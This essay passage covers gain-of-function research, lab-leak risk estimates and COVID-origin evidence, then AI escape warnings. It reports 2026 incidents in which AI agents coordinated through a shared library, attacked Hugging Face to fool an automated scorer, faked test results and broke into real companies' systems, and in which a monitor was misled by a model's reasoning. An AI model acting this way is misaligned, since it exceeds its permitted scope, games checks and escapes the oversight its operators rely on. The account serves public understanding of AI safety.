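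In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. MERS is a severe respiratory disease caused by a relative of the SARS virus. The government asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The NIH identified 18 projects that might be affected, and the government later exempted some of the coronavirus work. Surveillance and vaccine development continued.

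### The flu that came back in 1977

Critics could also point to a flu virus that spread around the world after people released it, probably by mistake. In May 1977, an H1N1 virus appeared in northeast China, twenty years after H1N1 had disappeared from people. It soon reached the Soviet Union and then most other countries.

Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, reported that only four of the 566 amino acids in the 1977 virus's main surface protein differed from those in strains collected around 1950. Flu viruses change constantly as they spread, so one that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years should have differed much more. *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) also found decades of evolution missing, which suggested that someone had kept the virus in a freezer.

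The virus was mild, and it mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to H1N1 before. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total, fell ill within nine days.

Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial was the most likely cause of the 1977 flu epidemic. Soviet and Chinese scientists were testing live, weakened flu vaccines at the time, and many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of weakened strains. C. M. Chu, a leading Chinese virologist, later told a colleague that the virus came from trials in which several thousand military recruits were exposed to live H1N1. The trials may have been a response to the 1976 swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix, which had raised fears of an epidemic that never came.

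Rozo and Gronvall's case against a laboratory accident is weaker. The World Health Organization (WHO) ruled one out at the time, but it did so by asking the laboratories concerned. Rozo and Gronvall argue that a single leak would not have produced nearly identical outbreaks in three parts of China at about the same time. But *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* reports that genetic differences date the release to about a year before anyone detected the virus, which would have given it time to spread from a single leak. A January 2026 paper, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attributes the outbreak to an accidental release during laboratory activities.

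On either account, the virus escaped control as defined here, and it spread around the world. The case is poor evidence about how often modern laboratories leak, because flu researchers in 1977 worked with few of today's precautions. The virus was also an old natural strain that nobody had made more dangerous.

### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to put a number on the risk. US laboratories working with the most strictly regulated pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They then took a range of 5% to 60% for the chance that one worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a global outbreak:

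0.2% × 5% ≈ 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

This gives the chance of starting a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work. A second set of records, from the NIH's infectious disease laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. The same multiplication gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of starting a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

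Their estimate of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths does not match their assumptions. A pandemic that infected 24% to 38% of seven billion people and killed 1% to 60% of those infected would cause about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. They probably meant the lower figure to be 20 million, since that matches their later figure of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, repeats the 2 million figure.

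Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same US records but adjusted them for his own laboratory in Rotterdam, to which ten people had access. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would happen there less than once in 33 billion years. That is at most 3 × 10^−11 per laboratory-year, compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of 10^−4 to 10^−3.

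The table lists the adjustments that account for the difference. Each one divides the risk by the number shown, and together they divide it by about 40 million.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four recorded infections was viral, so he counts fewer than one | 4 | Zero cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15% a year |
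| He counts risk per person with access, for a laboratory of ten people | 3.4 | Many people with access rarely go in; records of hours actually worked give about 1% per worker-year |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Some credit is due, but the number is arbitrary |
| Workers have had an H5N1 vaccine | 3 | Many of the recorded infections already occurred despite vaccines and drugs, so this counts them twice |
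| Workers take an antiviral drug after any exposure | 5 | As above; it also requires someone to notice the exposure |
| A vaccinated, treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 at best |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | Nothing if nobody notices the infection |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets and spreads less well in people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for doing the experiments |

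The two factors of 100 matter most. Without them, Fouchier's figure would be once in 3.3 million years. Both depend on someone noticing the exposure in time. If one infection in a hundred went unnoticed, and the infected worker therefore spread the virus like anyone else, Fouchier's final risk would be about a hundred times higher, however good the precautions were in the other 99 cases.

The CDC's accidents show how several precautions can fail together. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that in the anthrax and H5N1 cases, and in a later mix-up involving Ebola, staff moved dangerous material out of the high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless. People in the receiving laboratory would have had no vaccine, no drugs, no airtight cabinet and no reason to go into quarantine. Fouchier multiplied the factors together, which assumes that each precaution would work regardless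 of whether the others had failed. As with the colliders, an estimate this small mostly reflects confidence in the argument behind it.

Fouchier was right about some of the weaknesses in the opposing argument. A figure for all level 3 laboratories is a poor guide to one with much better equipment. Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation also assumed that the virus would spread among people, which nobody knew. And according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, none of the 11 laboratory infections reported in the US at all containment levels from 2004 to 2010 killed anyone or spread to another person. Most of those pathogens, however, don't spread between people nearly as well as flu does.

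The last row of the table raises a problem for supporters of the research. If ferret-adapted viruses spread poorly in people, the experiments are safer but less useful for identifying which wild viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a hypothetical example in which only a quarter of the engineered strains would be dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered very high, and officials relying on the results would prepare for the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier answered that researchers can still learn fundamentals from an imperfect animal model, as they do from mice in immunology. That is a reasonable defense of the experiments as basic science, but not as an early warning system.

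### The Gryphon assessment and the 2017 rules

The government paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent risk-benefit analysis, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon judged that there was too little data on human error in laboratories to predict accident rates reliably. It therefore assessed how much altered strains change the risk compared with natural ones, as Casagrande (2016) described in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. This made it possible to rank experiments without agreeing on their absolute risk. Some alterations added much more risk than others, so it made little sense to judge all gain-of-function research together.

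People nevertheless took absolute figures from the report. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites it for a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in US research on potential pandemic pathogens would cause a global pandemic. That range covers the whole country, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's covers one laboratory, so comparing the two directly makes Gryphon's estimate look too high. Even the low end of Gryphon's range is more than half a million times Fouchier's figure for Rotterdam, a gap far too large for the number of American laboratories to explain. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to comment on the report, which ran to about a thousand pages, and limited *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* to the chapter on accidents.

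On the advisory board's recommendation, the government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. According to the definitions quoted in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the review covered work that made a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, if the result was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Natural pathogens did not count as enhanced. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for the government to publish each review before the experiment began. The paper appeared on January 22, 2020, the day before Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan.

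### Where COVID-19 came from

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was first detected in Wuhan in December 2019. Its closest known relatives live in bats in southern China and Southeast Asia. It could have reached people through the wildlife trade, as SARS probably did in 2002, or through research. If research was the source, scientists might have engineered the virus, or a natural virus might have infected someone who collected or studied it. Only the engineered case would be an example of gain-of-function research going wrong.

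The case for an animal source rests mainly on the Huanan market, which sold live wild mammals. Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 of the earliest known patients and found them clustered around the market, even for patients with no known link to it. Swabs from the market that tested positive for the virus were concentrated where traders sold live animals, and some also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and transmit the virus. Two slightly different lineages circulated early on, and some of the same researchers argue that the virus jumped to people at least twice. A correction to their analysis later weakened the statistical support for that claim.

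Nobody has found an infected animal. Chinese investigators tested hundreds of samples from animals in and around the market and all were negative, but traders had removed the live mammals before anyone could test them. The swabs show that the virus and the animals were in the same place, but they don't show that the animals were infected. Doctors also looked for early cases partly by asking about the market, which may have exaggerated how closely cases clustered around it.

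The case for a laboratory source begins with location. Wuhan is more than a thousand kilometers from the bats that carry the closest relatives of SARS-CoV-2, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses. The institute did some of its coronavirus work at biosafety level 2, with fewer precautions than Fouchier's laboratory used. SARS-CoV-2 also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells and which no other known virus in its immediate group has. In 2018 the institute and American partners had proposed inserting such sites into bat coronaviruses. The US defense research agency rejected the proposal, and there is no public evidence that anyone did the work.

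This evidence is also circumstantial. More distantly related coronaviruses have evolved furin cleavage sites naturally, and the wildlife trade can carry a virus across China as easily as a scientist can. Laboratories have leaked the closely related SARS virus before. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. But those laboratories were known to hold the virus, whereas US intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they had no indication that the Wuhan institute held SARS-CoV-2 or a close ancestor before the pandemic.

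US intelligence agencies disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored natural exposure to an infected animal, all with low confidence, meaning that the information was too limited or doubtful to support a firm conclusion. The FBI favored a laboratory-related incident with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. The CIA, previously undecided, also favored a laboratory-related origin in January 2025, with low confidence. German newspapers reported that year that Germany's foreign intelligence service had estimated in 2020 that the chance of a laboratory accident was 80% or more, but the service has not published its evidence.

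The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence on Covid-19 supported spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not properly investigate a laboratory accident or rule one out, because China had not supplied information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and records of the Wuhan laboratories' safety practices. One member resigned over the report, and three others asked to have their names taken off it.

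The published scientific data favor an animal source, mainly because there is much more data about the market than about the laboratories. This is partly because of what China has allowed others to see. In September 2026, more than a year after the WHO group's report, the Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), still described people as divided over whether the virus was engineered or spread from wild or farmed animals.

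### From review to prohibition

The pandemic made pathogen research a political issue in the United States. In May 2024 the White House issued new rules that combined two older review systems and covered more experiments. The rules were still narrower than an earlier draft, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus. He found them clearer than the old ones but regretted that the public would learn little about the risky projects.

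The 2024 rules did not take effect on May 6, 2025, as planned. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the rules. The NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Officials missed their deadline by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

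The government released the replacement on July 28, 2026. The U.S. government policy bars federal support for research on any biological agent that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
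- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. Work that might meet the definition can get federal money only after a new independent board confirms that it does not. Scientists who find that their work may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people on the government's list of concern.

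Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, defended the policy by arguing that some kinds of research are too risky to pursue at all, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The 2014 pause and the 2017 review had assumed that officials could weigh risks against benefits case by case. A ban makes more sense if the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody trusts the estimates of those risks and benefits.

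Microbiologists objected mainly to the breadth of the definitions. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written" and warned that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a California hospital, told Infection Control Today that ending the research "undermines our primary defense" (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the study of the 1977 flu, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

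Some evidence supports the complaint about breadth. Huxiu reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 under the executive order, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis is a serious disease, but it is very different from the fast-moving pandemic that Lipsitch and Inglesby had warned about. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that suspended work would stay suspended until the agency had written its own detailed rules.

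The policy partly answers these objections. It allows the development of vaccines and treatments, some work with foreign scientists, and faster review in emergencies. It also excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. But a footnote to the ban calls for weighing the benefits of vaccines and drugs against the possible harm, without explaining how that fits with an outright prohibition. Much will depend on the review board. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

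Officials planned to implement it from mid-November 2026. Laboratories without federal money can continue their work. In August the NIH also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, first issued in 1976, with a policy for all biological hazards (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

### Why the warning is still undecided

No publicly known outbreak has come from an H5N1 virus altered to spread between mammals, but very few laboratories have done this work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 worldwide as of 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten years of work in 14 laboratories, or 140 laboratory-years, would have about a 1% to 13% chance of causing at least one pandemic. Both they and Fouchier would therefore have expected a decade without such a pandemic, so the lack of one hardly helps to decide between them. The pauses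 also reduced the amount of research, so the warning may have made itself less likely to come true.

At these rates, fourteen laboratories would cause a pandemic every 70 to 700 years on average, while natural ones have occurred about every 30 years. So even if his critics' numbers are correct, Fouchier was right that the next flu pandemic will probably be natural. But the engineered virus might be far deadlier than a typical pandemic strain, and people can choose not to add the laboratories' risk.

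Finding the source of COVID-19 would fully confirm the warning about gain-of-function research only if the virus proved to be engineered. If a natural virus had leaked from a laboratory, critics would have strong evidence that containment can fail disastrously, but not that making viruses more dangerous had caused the pandemic. Proof of an animal source would leave the risk from laboratories as uncertain as before.

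Better records from laboratories would help more. Fouchier's estimate depends on workers noticing when they have been exposed. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate relies on reports that they believe miss many infections. Regularly testing everyone who handles these viruses, even if they feel well, would begin to show how often infections go unnoticed.

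## The warning that machines would escape control, 1951–2026

The warning about thinking machines is older than every other warning described so far except the one about igniting the atmosphere. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that such machines would soon surpass human abilities. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he reasoned that the machines would not die and could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits", so people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk that year he mentioned one defense, "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought people would still feel humbled.

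Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that a machine that learns can find strategies its designers did not foresee and carry them out faster than people can follow. If its instructions are wrong, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This danger does not require the machine to want anything. Wiener's example was the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

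Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program had learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. He argued that "a machine is not a genie," that it has no will of its own, and that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's. He accepted that a machine might design a better one, but only after someone had told it how to proceed.

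Samuel had a good answer to anyone who expected computers to rebel, but it didn't address Wiener's fear that a machine would carry out a badly chosen instruction too well. Robert Morris's worm later did damage without a will of its own. Samuel's premise also fits today's AI models less well, because developers don't write out the rules these models follow. They train a model on vast amounts of text, then reward it for good results, and often cannot predict how it will go about a task.

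In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might escape human control. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

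Good's argument depends on improvements becoming self-sustaining, but he did not calculate the threshold at which they would. Suppose one improvement adds 10% to a system's original ability, and each later improvement adds *r* times as much as the one before. All the improvements together add 20% if *r* is 0.5 and 100% if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is one or more, the gains continue until something else runs out, such as computer chips. Good assumed that *r* would be high enough. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned about models improving themselves and called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

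The full warning combines three claims: that AI systems will act outside their instructions, that people will be unable to stop them, and that the result will be a catastrophe. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third. Until recently, the evidence for all three came mostly from argument and laboratory tests, but in 2026 AI systems broke into real companies' computers.

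### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of *agents*, which are copies of a model that carry out a task on their own by running commands on a computer. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way.

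Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the behavior of AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software library. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

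The investigators inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning that these models write out as they work. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and expected an automated scorer to check how they got the answer. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI was not running it, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

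Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason, and 21 cited helping other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

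At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained faked results, all of them small tests. Almost all of this was meant to fool the automated scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people were harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face.

The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain than the rest. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details, although Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed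 any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### How the attack ended

The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. Early on July 12 many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that it missed earlier signs. After a security alert in late June, its staff found agents using the software library as a message board, but those on call decided not to stop the test. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the library, OpenAI took it offline and began closing the holes they had used. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages.

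Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the break-in on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity on its systems. By then, agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's research network, some of them using keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the main model involved. Four days later it found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down.

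These events are strong evidence that AI systems can act outside their instructions. The agents were told to use one particular flaw in one program, and many wrote that Hugging Face was off limits.

The evidence on whether people can stop such systems is mixed. The attack meets the definition of escape used here, because it spread before anyone who could stop it understood what was happening. An attempt to close one route while letting the tests continue failed within days. But the number of agents grew because OpenAI kept launching more of them, and they ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, where the company was able to shut everything down once it decided to. The attack therefore falls well short of the stricter definition of loss of control, in which people have no clear way to regain it.

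It was also far from a catastrophe. The agents copied private code and some private data, and both companies had to repair their systems.

### Claude's break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It eventually found four incidents, involving four versions of Claude, in which a model had entered real organizations' systems during a security test. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because an outside company had set up the test incorrectly.

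In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

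Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. New copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When researchers added stronger hints that the targets were real and reran the model from points in the original record, it usually continued, stopping only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly.

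These incidents were small compared with the Hugging Face attack. Each of the seven runs involved a single copy of Claude working for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination, no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. Less reassuringly, when Mythos 5 was questioned later, it was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm if it was told that no outside observer would see its answer.

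One of the four models stopped by itself after detecting that its target was real. But it kept going in most reruns from the same record, so Anthropic thinks the stop may have been luck. The company learned of all four incidents only by searching old records, and it didn't find one from January until August. A monitoring system that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

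These cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face, because Anthropic had told the models to break into something and had not specified which systems were off limits. The cases also do not show whether people could have stopped Claude, since nobody tried. They do show that people may not notice when a model needs to be stopped, in which case an off switch does not help. Anthropic is also judging its own product, though METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

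### Faulty tests or early signs

Many security specialists saw the break-ins mainly as failures of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that familiar precautions still determine the outcome. Much of the evidence supports him. The companies had instructed their models to hack, with safeguards off, in environments that did not fully contain them. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports analysts' view that none of the break-ins would have happened without prompting, and raises the possibility that Anthropic's disclosure was partly marketing.

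Faulty tests do not explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions. OpenAI's trouble also began with office work rather than hacking. On May 8, an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet could not reach the files it needed, so it tried to get onto the internet by attacking the software library.

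Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, gave her personal view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. A year earlier, *Will there be warning shots?*, published by If Anyone Builds It as a companion to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, predicted that any warning signs would be ambiguous. People would say that the AI had tried to escape only in contrived tests, or was just playing a role. It also predicted that a truly superhuman system would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down.

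The prediction of ambiguity has held up well. The same article described society's response to earlier signs as a "collective shrug", which fits 2026 less well, since OpenAI interrupted its own training. It also cited gain-of-function research as a danger governments had failed to act on, and less than a year later the United States barred federal funding for the most dangerous work. The claim that a superhuman system would give no warning is much harder to test. If small failures support the claim and the absence of large ones does not count against it, almost nothing could refute it except living safely with such a system.

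The two readings are compatible. When a microbe leaks from a laboratory, containment has failed, but the seriousness of the leak depends on the microbe. In these cases, the systems that got out kept pursuing a test score past limits that some of them had acknowledged. Better isolation would have contained them but would not have changed that tendency.

The disagreement is about whether the tendency will grow as models become more capable. Anthropic has some encouraging evidence. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took such an action only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do to a real target.

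### From an open letter to a company's pause

In March 2023 an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The laboratories carried on, and by December AI Impacts could find no sign of a moratorium. Google had just announced its most capable model yet. Everyone had observed the biologists' moratorium of 1974, but it covered a much smaller field.

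The pauses of 2026 responded to specific failures. That summer, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defenses, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On September 20, an agent doing a search task found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the halt to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with outside tools. The company said it would resume only after confirming the repair and testing its defenses further. The halt ended on October 1, according to its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

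IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. People still stopped the run, but the kill switch's failure is a reason not to rely on any single method of stopping a model.

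Unlike the 1974 moratorium, this halt bound only OpenAI. Anthropic had said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The heads of both companies had nevertheless called for a general slowdown (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

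A pause of a week or two may be long enough to close a gap in a network and test the repair. The 2023 letter called for time to work on the larger problem of how to make powerful systems safe, and no company's pause in 2026 was long enough for that.

### No agreed estimate of the risk

There is no accepted way to calculate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The physicists of 1946 could compare two rates of energy flow, but AI researchers have no equivalent theory of how capable systems behave, and no one has yet observed a system more capable than people at everything.

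Estimates therefore vary widely. AI Impacts collected several in 2023. Two researchers who call themselves AI optimists put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book behind the article on warning shots, thought a powerful AI built with current methods would be "roughly certain to kill everybody".

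The three claims in the warning help explain why informed people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ so much. That chance is roughly the probability that systems act outside their instructions, times the probability that people then cannot stop them, times the probability that the result is catastrophic. After 2026 the first probability is close to one for at least some small violations. If the other two are 10% each, the chance of catastrophe is about 1%, and if they are 90% each, it is about 81%. The break-ins are compatible with either estimate, because people regained control each time and the systems involved were not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

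Few people have said what level of risk would be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit might be as high as 2% if AI would also answer humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that a 2% chance of extinction amounts to about 160 million expected deaths.

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10% for such outcomes resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI. Different groups gave the two estimates, but the second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely.

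## Which past cases are a fair comparison for AI

No accepted theory gives the chance of an AI catastrophe, so many people look to history instead. If earlier warnings about runaway technology mostly came to nothing, perhaps this one will too. History is a reasonable place to start, but the answer depends heavily on which earlier cases one counts.

### Predicting from similar cases

A car insurer cannot know how a particular customer will drive, so it looks at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to help predict it. The share of them who crashed is the *base rate*.

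The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this method in the 1970s, because people planning a project tend to think about its details and ignore how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had made this mistake himself on a team writing a school curriculum, which expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years. In a 1993 paper, he and Dan Lovallo contrasted the *inside view*, a prediction based on the details of a case, with the *outside view*, a prediction based on similar cases. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* still defines the terms this way.

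The outside view works well for everyday plans. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so detailed planning had only made people more optimistic.

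Every case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can conflict. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave an invented example. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so it is unclear whether he should go. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which here would be English tuberculosis patients in Madeira. But narrow classes contain few cases, and the narrowest contains only the case in question. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that no useful definition of probability avoids the problem, because the chance of anything depends on which facts one takes as given.

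### Laplace's rule

A formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of class can matter. If something happened in *k* of *n* past cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The formula assumes that the cases are interchangeable and that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. It never gives zero, because something that has not happened yet may still happen.

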